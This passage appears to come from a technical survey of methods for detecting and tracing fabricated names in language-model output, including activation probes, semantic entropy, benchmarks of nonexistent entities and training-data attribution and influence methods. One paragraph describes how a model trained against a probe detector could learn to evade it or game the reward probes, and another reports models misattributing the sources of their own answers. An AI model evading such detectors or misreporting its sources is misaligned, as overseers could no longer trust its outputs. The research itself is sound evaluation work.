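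Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token where a fabrication begins. They report that an observing model can do this at least as well as the model that wrote the text, even when the observer is smaller. The task is difficult for both. When one small model examined its own text, the most precise detector found 23% of the starting points, and 46% of its flags were wrong.

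Probes also work on observing models, which read the text but did not write it, so the probes are less likely to depend on an internal sign that the writer is making a name up. The observer's activations may instead reflect how well the name fits what it learned in training, and people who are obscure to one model are usually obscure to others. This would also explain why Obeso and colleagues' probes did worse on text from larger models, since that text may contain true facts that a smaller observer never learned.

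Studies agree less about whether probes transfer between subjects. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on medical questions and also helped to identify wrong answers to maths problems, which contain few names. But in *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that probes trained on one dataset often did little better than guessing on another. Their figures are not entirely reliable, since the text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on one dataset while the table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. Neither result shows how well probes work in languages other than English, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested only English and Obeso and colleagues excluded other languages from HealthBench.

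### What the probe has learned

A high probe score might mean that a name is fabricated, that it is unfamiliar, that the model was unsure what to write, or that Claude would fail to verify it. These often occur together, so a probe could perform well by detecting any of them.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by a misleading association. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". When an answer was wrong, they stopped the rest of the network from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the error *associated* if the change was large, as when a model might answer "Chicago" because it strongly connects Obama with that city, and *unassociated* if the change was small,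 as when a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston guesses that she was born in Portland.

They then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
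| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the activations did, so for these errors the probes may be detecting little more than familiarity. The activations contained some information about associated errors that page views lacked, but too little to detect those errors reliably.

An invented Dr Vasquez probably resembles the first kind of error. The false claim that Mark Walters embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation looks more like the second kind, since he really was the foundation's spokesman. If so, probes are weakest on some of the errors that most harm real people. But Cheang and colleagues tested only short completions. A probe may do better if it is trained on long answers in which Claude has marked the misused names.

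Claude's labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into text based on Wikipedia, Claude found 81% of them but also rejected 16% of the correct entities. At those rates, an answer with ten fabricated entities and 90 real ones would get about eight correct "fabricated" labels and 14 mistaken ones. Many of the mistaken labels are probably on real people and works that are hard to find online, which would teach the probe to treat obscure entities as fabricated.

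### Controls that would separate the explanations

To test whether a probe detects only familiarity, researchers could compare invented people with real people who are equally rare in the training data, and true with false statements about the same famous people. Such a probe would fail at both. To test whether a probe detects only the model's confidence, they could compare fabricated and supported names to which the model gave the same probability.

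Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text would show whether the activations add anything. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's simple text-only control, which compares the wording of right and wrong answers, scored almost perfectly on a popular dataset whose prompts include both answers. A high score on that dataset therefore doesn't show that a probe has found anything in the activations. For names, a text-only classifier might learn that page numbers in citations are wrong more often than countries. Obeso and colleagues' probes can't depend only on differences between types of entity, because they worked about equally well within each type, including people, dates and organisations.

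To test whether the probe has learned to predict Claude's mistakes, people could check a sample of names and see whether the probe's scores match Claude's labels on the names where they disagree with Claude. When Obeso and colleagues replaced the test labels with ones from Claude Opus 4, the AUC rose by about 0.01. But both labellers are Anthropic models that search the same web, so they may make the same mistakes. Either might label an invented Elena Vasquez as real because Zenodo lists 77 papers under that name.

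### Training a model with probes

Probes can also provide the rewards for training a model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards* (February 2026). One probe locates the entities in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is fabricated. If that estimate is high, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct what it wrote. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for training all four probes. Using the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini judge every response would have cost an estimated $344,000.

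The complete system reduced fabrications by 58%. Training accounted for only 10 percentage points of this, so without the probes the trained model would still produce about 90 fabrications for every 100 from the original model. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the text that followed more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from fabrications that the retractions and corrections resolved directly. Letting the untrained model correct itself in the same way reduced its fabrications by roughly 31% in total.

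Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it. If high probe scores lower the reward, the model might keep inventing names but change its activations so that the probe no longer detects them. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by rewarding good retractions and corrections instead of low scores from the detection probe. They also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model can't change the copy's activations directly, though it could still learn to write false corrections that the reward probes score highly.

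Prasad and colleagues used Gemini, rather than the probes, to check the trained model's answers for fabrications. Gemini found 10% fewer fabrications in its ordinary answers, which still contained about 63 entities each, so the model had not improved merely by naming fewer things. This is reasonable evidence that training removed some fabrications and not just the signal the probes detect. But Gemini had also supplied the training labels, so the model could have learned to write falsehoods that Gemini tends to miss. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, and they accept that longer training might still lead to evasion.

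A stronger test would have people check names generated before and after training without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose they confirm 100 fabrications in each set, and the probe catches 60 before training but only 30 afterwards. Training would then have weakened the signal without reducing the fabrications.

### A score without a source

Like the recognition features, a probe can't show which documents a name came from, because it applies the same weights **w** to every name and outputs a single number per token. Claude found web pages that supported many of the entities it labelled, but Obeso and colleagues trained the probe only on the labels, and the model may have learned the names elsewhere. The citation counts that Zhong and colleagues decoded from activations also indicate how well known a paper is but not which documents mention it.

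If "Elena Vasquez" scores 0.05 and the probe is well calibrated for this kind of text, the labeller would judge about 5% of entities with that score to be fabricated. The score gives some reason to think that she exists and that the name fits its context. It doesn't show which Elena Vasquez the answer is about, or which paper to open to check the answer's claims about her.

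## Testing a name by questioning the model

Most chatbot users can't read the model's activations, but they can ask it the same question again. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, so at least two were wrong. Several tests build on this idea. They need only the model's answers, so they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

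### Measuring disagreement

Comparing answers word for word would exaggerate how much they disagree, because "Elena Vasquez led the study" and "The study's leader was Elena Vasquez" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead:

1. They ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, and let it draw its words at random each time.
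2. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. They compute the *semantic entropy* of the groups. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls in group *i*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose we ask a model ten times who led a 2019 study of naps. If it answers Elena Vasquez nine times and Paolo Rossi once, the semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. If it answers Vasquez four times, Rossi three times and Okafor three times, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 1.09. Complete agreement gives 0, and ten different answers give ln 10, or 2.30. If the model's token probabilities are available, we can use them instead of counting answers, but the two versions performed about equally well.

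The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*, false answers that are also arbitrary, so that another random draw could have produced a different one. Across six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.69. A third method, in which the model was shown its answer and asked whether it was true, scored 0.70.

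The grouping can separate answers that agree. One model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer. "E. Vasquez" and "Elena Vasquez" could be separated in the same way. Namesakes are a bigger problem. If we ask where Elena Vasquez works, and five answers describe the sleep researcher while five describe the cellist, the semantic entropy is 0.69 even though every answer is true of one of them.

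### Asking whether a work exists and who wrote it

One can also vary the question when testing a book or article. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for it in quotation marks returned any results. In a check of 100 titles, each of four experts agreed with the Bing result on at least 99. By this measure, 47% of GPT-4's titles and 60% to 77% of the other models' titles were fabricated.

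Agrawal and colleagues then questioned each model about its own titles. For the *direct* question, they asked ten times whether the work exists, and the score was the share of yes answers. For the *indirect* question, they asked three times, in separate conversations, who wrote the work, and the model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped. If two lists each name Rossi and Chen and the third names only Novak, the three pairs of lists overlap by 100%, 0% and 0%, and the score is the average, 33%. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw.

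For GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUC of 0.88 and the best direct question 0.89. The indirect question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two kinds of question worked best for every model, but no method was much use on the smaller Llama 2 models.

Some invented titles passed the indirect test. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it named as the authors Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A real paper can fail if the model can't produce its authors' names. Judging by Zhong and colleagues' results, this would happen to most obscure papers, including many whose authors GPT-4o could pick from a list.

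Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten newer models for references, ran each request three times, and looked for the results in three scholarly databases. References that a model gave in only one of the three runs matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or three runs. Titles were also more likely to match when more than one model gave them. Those from a single model matched 16.5% of the time, those from two models 87.4%, and those from three or more 95.6%.

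The contrast is large, but Naser counted near matches as fabricated, and they made up 58.3% of the references in that category. An automated web search found that 71 of a sample of 75 near matches were real. The share of real references among those given only once is therefore probably well above 28.6%.

Naser's scoring could also accept wrong names. Naser scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepted anything that reached 80. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors would pass. Repetition is therefore decent evidence that a work exists, but weaker evidence that the named people wrote it.

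Agreement between models is also less independent than it looks. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs, probably because they were trained similarly. Since the real works that models cite tend to be famous, keeping only repeated references would probably discard many real but obscure ones.

### Asking about things that do not exist

Researchers can measure how readily a model makes things up by asking it about something they know doesn't exist. A correct response declines to answer or states that the thing doesn't exist, and any detail supplied about it counts as an error.

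*HalluLens* (2025) uses invented animals, plants and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica", as well as businesses, events and products that language models made up. *HALoGEN* (2025) includes questions about hypothetical meetings between two historical figures, and counts a response that denies the meeting took place as declining to answer. Both names in such a question belong to real people, and only the claim link is missing, as in the false accusation against Mark Walters.

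In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger test by recombining parts of real terms and titles into names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept the 62,411 names that never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then questioned six small open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights, about these names. The models failed to decline 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Models therefore seem to invent more when a question presupposes that a name is real, as many ordinary questions about people do.

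The models differed widely. Over all the questions, Gemma 3 12B failed 73.3% of the time and declined 26.7%, while Llama 3.1 8B failed 7.3% and declined 92.7%. But the models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about common, real things. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which a model declined to answer and found false or made-up details in 11.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with real ones that appeared at most 15 times in the collection. Across models and types of question, how often models declined to answer about invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare real names, but only 0.32 with the rate for common ones. They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones when researchers study how models behave. The same result suggests that a refusal is little help in telling whether a name is invented or just rare.

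PhantomBench covers terms, events, places and creative works but not people. Nonexistent people are harder to invent because most plausible full names belong to somebody, so the test also has to specify a role, as Brzezinka did with made-up athletes.

### Scoring biographies fact by fact

For people who do exist, researchers can use FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model's score is the average percentage of atomic facts in its biographies that the reference source supports, excluding biographies it declines to write. A model that writes all of 100 biographies and scores 70% may therefore be more useful than one that writes only the 20 easiest and scores 90%, so comparing models requires both the score and the number of biographies written.

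FActScore can't test claims about people its reference source doesn't cover. Farquhar and colleagues tried to check biographies using only the model's answers. They had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online, and extracted 150 claims. They then turned each claim into questions. For example, "She studied psychology in Madrid" might become "Where did she study?" and "What did she study?" GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, because one version might describe the person's family and the next her career. This may be one reason semantic entropy did poorly when Obeso and colleagues applied it to continuations of long answers.

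This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The result is encouraging, but with only 21 people it is not very precise. The method also assumes that each name refers to one real person. A model that consistently merges two namesakes could give stable answers to every question about the combined person.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) also asks for short overviews of named things, but it adds context to each name and tells the model to decline if it doesn't know the subject well enough. The added context should make it easier to tell an invented fact from a fact about a namesake.

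### How often current models answer wrongly

Recent models still give many wrong closed-book answers, but the number depends heavily on how often they decline to answer. The table shows results from two sets of difficult factual questions.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined, unsure or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
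| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The top two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an independent benchmark. It publishes measures of accuracy and error, and a net score that is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The remaining figures are calculated from these and are approximate. The last row comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model. It isn't comparable with the other rows because it uses Anthropic's own questions.

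Fable got more questions right than Gemini but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The gap looks wider on the benchmark's "hallucination rate", which is about 69% for Fable and 11% for Gemini. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guessed when it should have declined.

A low hallucination rate alone is not a good reason to choose a model. In the September 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer.

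Newer models don't necessarily decline to answer questions more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

None of these results is specifically about people. Artificial Analysis divides its questions by field, such as law, health and business, so the figures don't show how often a model would give the wrong name for a researcher or a judge.

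### Stable answers without a source

A model that repeats an answer has a stable tendency to produce it. That tendency may come from learning the answer in a reliable document, but it may also come from a common misconception or a habit of using a particular name. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that semantic entropy and a related method, SelfCheck, depend only on the probabilities of the model's answers. A true name and an invented one therefore get the same score if the model gives them equally consistently.

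Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same as the model's most likely answer, and *inconsistent* otherwise. The table shows the range of AUCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers, across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
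|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to do poorly, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. The more informative findings are that the other methods also got worse, and that larger models in the same families made far fewer inconsistent errors but no fewer self-consistent ones. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeated sampling can't reveal.

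Asking a different model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But a falsehood that is widespread online could still produce the same error in both. For example, many models might agree that Jacob Horn kept a colonial diary if enough of their training documents treat the Horn Papers as genuine.

Default names could make repeated questioning fail in the same way. If a model answered "Marcus Chen" all ten times, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Voss asked it to name a software developer in a novel, the semantic entropy would be 0, the same score as a perfectly certain answer. But Voss asked for a fictional character, so the model might not credit real papers to Marcus Chen as consistently.

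Zhong and colleagues' results don't settle this. The wrong authors in their study had a realistic mix of names across thousands of papers, but a model could produce that mix by giving each paper different false authors and still repeat the same ones whenever someone asks about that paper. GPT-4's answers about Hillier and Lieberman show that this can happen, though in that case the model took the names from a work with a similar title.

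To find out how common the problem is, researchers would have to ask factual questions the model doesn't have the answer to, such as who wrote a paper with an invented title or a very obscure real one. They would ask each question many times in separate conversations, tell the model it may decline, and record how often it declines, gives varying names or repeats one false name. They would also have to ask the same model to make up names for fictional researchers, to see whether the repeated names are its defaults. If the model often gave the same default name in all its answers to a factual question, semantic entropy would be unreliable for the names that look most suspicious to someone who has seen the defaults.

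A reader can run a small version of this check. If a chatbot consistently credits a paper to Elena Vasquez, the reader can ask it who wrote several similar papers with made-up titles. If it names her for those too, its consistency about the original paper is very weak evidence that she wrote it.

### Asking the model where it learned something

When asked where it learned that Dr Vasquez studied naps, a model may name a journal article or a newspaper. Its weights don't contain a list of the documents that shaped them, and it generates this reply in the same way as any other answer. The source it names may simply be a likely place for such a finding to appear.

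No study seems to have compared models' reports about their training with what they were trained on. The nearest evidence concerns reports about information in the prompt. These are much easier to check, because researchers can remove the information and see whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found both missed and false attributions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When a user's suggestion influenced its answer, the model never attributed the answer to the suggestion. When tool outputs, metadata or claims of expertise made no difference to the answer, the model still credited them about half the time.

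If a model can't reliably report the influence of text that is still in its context, there is little reason to trust its reports about documents from its training. The comparison is inexact, though, and *Did the Model Use That?* also reports that suitable training improves a model's reports about its prompt. Such training might also improve its reports about training documents. Checking those reports would require a version of the counterfactual test in which researchers know which documents the model saw.

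One could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same invented fact, one on articles from a named newspaper and the other on articles from a named journal, and then ask each copy where it learned the fact. If both named the journal, their answers would not reflect their training. If each named the right publication, the result would be encouraging but ambiguous, because each copy could have learned to associate the fact with a publication mentioned in the text. If the training text never named the publication, the model would have no way to learn where the text came from.

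A source that a model names can be useful even if the model did not learn the claim from it. If the article exists and reports Dr Vasquez's study of naps, the reader has found support for the claim.

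## Tracing a name to documents in the training data

A model's own account of where it learned a name is weak evidence, but someone with access to the training data can look for the source directly. They can do this in three ways, which may lead to different documents. Suppose a model writes, "Elena Vasquez was born in Valencia." A search for her name might find a concert programme that lists a cellist called Elena Vasquez. Researchers call a search for text that states the claim *attribution* or fact tracing. It might find a university page that gives the birthplace of a sleep researcher with the same name. *Influence* methods estimate which documents changed the model's output. They might give the highest score to a list of other Spanish scientists and their birthplaces that mentions neither woman.

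### Searching trillions of words

Reading the whole training data for every search would take far too long, so search programs index it in advance. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. In the text "Elena Vasquez met Elena Rossi", position 1 starts "Elena Vasquez met", position 2 starts "Vasquez met", and so on. In alphabetical order, the positions are 4, 1, 3, 5, 2. The two places where "Elena" occurs, 4 and 1, are side by side, and the program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search.

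For a text of 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings. The index uses 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for a text of that size. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine counted a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this engine to compare whole answers with training data. Their system works with the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo 2 32B, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system has five steps:

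1. For each word in the answer, it finds the longest run of text starting there that also appears verbatim in the data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence, and the system drops any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, meaning those that are long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' test, would keep 23.
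3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with *BM25*, a standard keyword method that gives more credit for sharing rare words with a query than for sharing common ones. The query here is the user's question together with the answer.

The first step needs only one lookup per word, which finds where the rest of the answer would fall in the sorted list. The longest match must be with one of the two entries next to that position. The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

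### From a match to a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. An example from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows why. A model wrote a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, and the runs of text that matched training documents included "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The first almost certainly comes from text about her, but the second doesn't contain her name and could come from a page about someone else, such as a tennis player. The survey describes the matches as memorised content, but a model could write a phrase as ordinary as the second without having memorised any particular document.

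Finding the full name in a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the output either. If 500 pages in the data contain "Elena Vasquez", all of them may be about the cellist. Even if they are about the right woman, the model might have produced her name without any particular one of them.

A model can also draw on a document without matching its text. It can learn a fact from one wording and express it in another, or combine facts from two documents. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each changed name interrupts the match with the original. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method, because the short fragments that still matched also occurred in many other files. Changing the names in a biography would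 presumably cause the same problem.

Finding no match can be more informative than finding one. If a full name appears nowhere in the complete training data, the model can't have copied it whole from there and has probably assembled it from parts. But the searcher has to try different spellings, initials and accents before concluding this. In Zhong and colleagues' search for paper titles, capitalising every word removed nearly all the matches.

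Infini-gram can also search for documents that contain several phrases, such as "Elena Vasquez" and "Valencia". This is closer to searching for the claim, but it would also find a review of a concert the cellist gave in Valencia, so someone still has to read the page. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user checks a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle by opening a matching document and following the link to the web page it came from.

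### The influence function

To estimate whether a training document caused an output, we need to know what the model would have written if it had not been trained on that document. The *influence function* estimates this without retraining the model. It comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. The derivation below follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

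Let *L*(*q*) be the model's *loss* on an output *q*, which is low when the model gives *q* a high probability. Training adjusts the weights **θ** to minimise the average loss over all *n* training documents. We want to know how much *L*(*q*) would rise if we removed a document *z* and retrained the model.

1. Removing *z* is the extreme case of making it count for less. We therefore add ε*L*(*z*) to the average loss. When ε is 0, nothing changes, and when ε is −1/*n*, the document is gone.
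2. The *gradient* of a loss lists how steeply it rises as each weight increases. At a minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero. It must still be zero at the new minimum after we change ε slightly, so the weights have to shift to compensate for the change in *z*'s contribution:

   **H** (d**θ**/dε) + **g**(*z*) = 0, and therefore d**θ**/dε = −**H**⁻¹**g**(*z*).

   Here **g**(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. **H** is the *Hessian*, a matrix that records how quickly the slopes of the average loss change as the weights move.
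3. The loss on *q* changes by its own gradient times this shift:

   d*L*(*q*)/dε = −**g**(*q*)ᵀ**H**⁻¹**g**(*z*).
4. Setting ε to −1/*n* gives the estimated rise in *L*(*q*) from removing *z*, which is **g**(*q*)ᵀ**H**⁻¹**g**(*z*)/*n*.

Since *n* is the same for every document, we can drop it when ranking them:

influence of *z* on *q* = **g**(*q*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ **g**(*z*).

A positive score means that the document made the output more likely. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, because they measure the effect of adding a document on the loss.)

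Consider a toy model with only two weights. The first affects what the model associates with Elena Vasquez, and the second affects how readily it names a Spanish city after "was born in". Suppose the gradient for the output "Elena Vasquez was born in Valencia" is (1, 2), and let **H** be the identity matrix, which leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| Document | Gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|
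| States that she was born in Valencia | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
| Lists other Spanish scientists' birthplaces | (0, 1) | 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

The list scores higher although it never mentions her. The score is correct because, in this example, the output depends more on the model's general tendency to name a Spanish city than on anything it learned about her.

The Hessian can reverse the order of the two documents. Suppose the average loss curves four times as sharply in the second direction, perhaps because many documents mention where Spanish people were born. The inverse Hessian then divides the second document's contribution by four, so its score falls to 0.5, and the document that states the fact comes first. The ranking therefore depends on how well we can estimate **H**. A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which is too large to store or invert.

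The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with large networks. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula measures, so it no longer estimates the effect of removing a document. Even an exact answer would vary by chance between training runs, and it would understate the effect of documents with many duplicates.

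### TRAK and TrackStar

Two well-known methods make the calculation affordable. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the model's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values. This reduces the network to a much simpler statistical model, a logistic regression, for which there is already a good formula for the effect of removing one example. They also multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it a great deal while roughly preserving the products that the formula needs. Apart from later refinements, the score is

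**φ**(*q*)ᵀ (**Φ**ᵀ**Φ**)⁻¹ **φ**(*z*) (1 − *p*),

where **φ** is a shortened gradient, **Φ** stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer for *z*. The matrix **Φ**ᵀ**Φ** replaces the Hessian. Because two training runs on the same data can produce different models, TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. It then sets the smallest scores to zero.

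Training even a few copies of a large model is very expensive. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, therefore designed TrackStar, which needs only one. For each document or output *x*, it computes

**G**(*x*) = **R**^(−1/2) **P** (**g**(*x*)/√**V**),

and the influence of *z* on *q* is the cosine of the angle between **G**(*z*) and **G**(*q*). Dividing by √**V** stops a few weights with unusually large gradients from dominating the result. The random matrix **P** shortens each gradient to 65,536 numbers. **R** reduces the effect of directions that many documents or test questions share, such as those that only reflect the wording "was born in the city of". The cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so a long document doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large.

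Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data, a web collection called C4. The shortened gradients took up 87 terabytes.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced FTRACE, the first benchmark for this problem. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state, and selected questions that the model could answer only after this training. The sentences that state the right fact should therefore be the source of the answer. To limit computation, they had each method pick out these sentences from a few hundred candidates.

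They measured success by *mean reciprocal rank*. Each question scores 1 if the top-ranked sentence states the fact, 1/2 if the first such sentence is in second place, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. The table shows the best result for each method.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.78 | 0.88 |
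| Similarity of gradients | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.64 | 1.00 |

BM25 did best on real facts, although it doesn't use the model. But the model had seen Wikipedia in pretraining and may already have partly learned many of these facts, so that later sentences added little. The invented facts avoided this problem by linking made-up things with names like "entity-4". These names also appeared in other forms, such as "IV-entity", to make keyword matching harder. The two methods that use the model were nearly perfect on the invented facts.

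Park and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether the sentences that state a fact are the ones the model needs to answer questions about it. On the benchmark's own measure, TRAK did worse than BM25, scoring 0.42 against 0.77. The researchers then removed the Wikipedia abstracts that each method picked for 50 questions, repeated the fine-tuning and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Abstracts removed | Fall in accuracy |
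|---|---|
| Those with the highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Those most similar to the question, by BM25 | 10% |
| Those labelled as stating the fact | 12% |

Removing the abstracts that state the answer had surprisingly little effect. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts, for instance that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It may also rely on patterns, inferring that someone from Korea is Korean from a sentence in which someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Some labels may also be wrong. Finally, the model was already pretrained before fine-tuning, and may have retained traces of the facts.

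Chang and colleagues found a similar split when they searched all of C4 for passages that influenced a model's answers on 5,415 facts. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten retrieved passages separately and averaged the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 0.83% |
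| TrackStar | 0.34 | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the answer. TrackStar should do well on the second test almost by design, because it selects passages whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the answer's, and a training step on a passage moves the weights along that passage's gradient. The test also measures a passage's effect on a finished model, which may differ from its effect when the model first trained on it.

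TRAK did very well in the removal experiment but failed almost completely at a larger scale. When Chang and colleagues' version ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences instead of about 300, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.40 to 0.001. Good results on a small set of candidates therefore don't reliably predict performance on a full training set.

A document that influences a model's answer about one person can be about someone else. In an example from Chang and colleagues, their model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage with the highest influence score was about Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California who shares only his first name. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. If so, its answer did not come from training text about Alemayehu Shumye.

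Some answers that the benchmark marked as wrong were about something else with the same name. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia. Reading the top passage, which described the Victoria Park in London, explains this answer better than any score does.

TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for models that were larger or had trained for longer. Chang and colleagues think this means that better models rely more on text that supports their answers. But they tested only three sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and even the largest model showed a large gap between attribution and influence.

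### Testing influence scores by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues removed documents from the pretraining data of small GPT-2-style models and then checked whether influence methods could find them, which none of the experiments above did. They used facts that link two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that mention both things. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two, if it was fairly rare. The facts that only the full model learned should depend at least partly on the removed sentences.

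The model trained on Wikipedia gave correct answers for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported well. The filtered model failed on only 261 of these, so it still answered about 60% correctly. The filter will have missed some sentences, such as those that use an unusual form of a name, but the filtered model could also guess many answers from other text.

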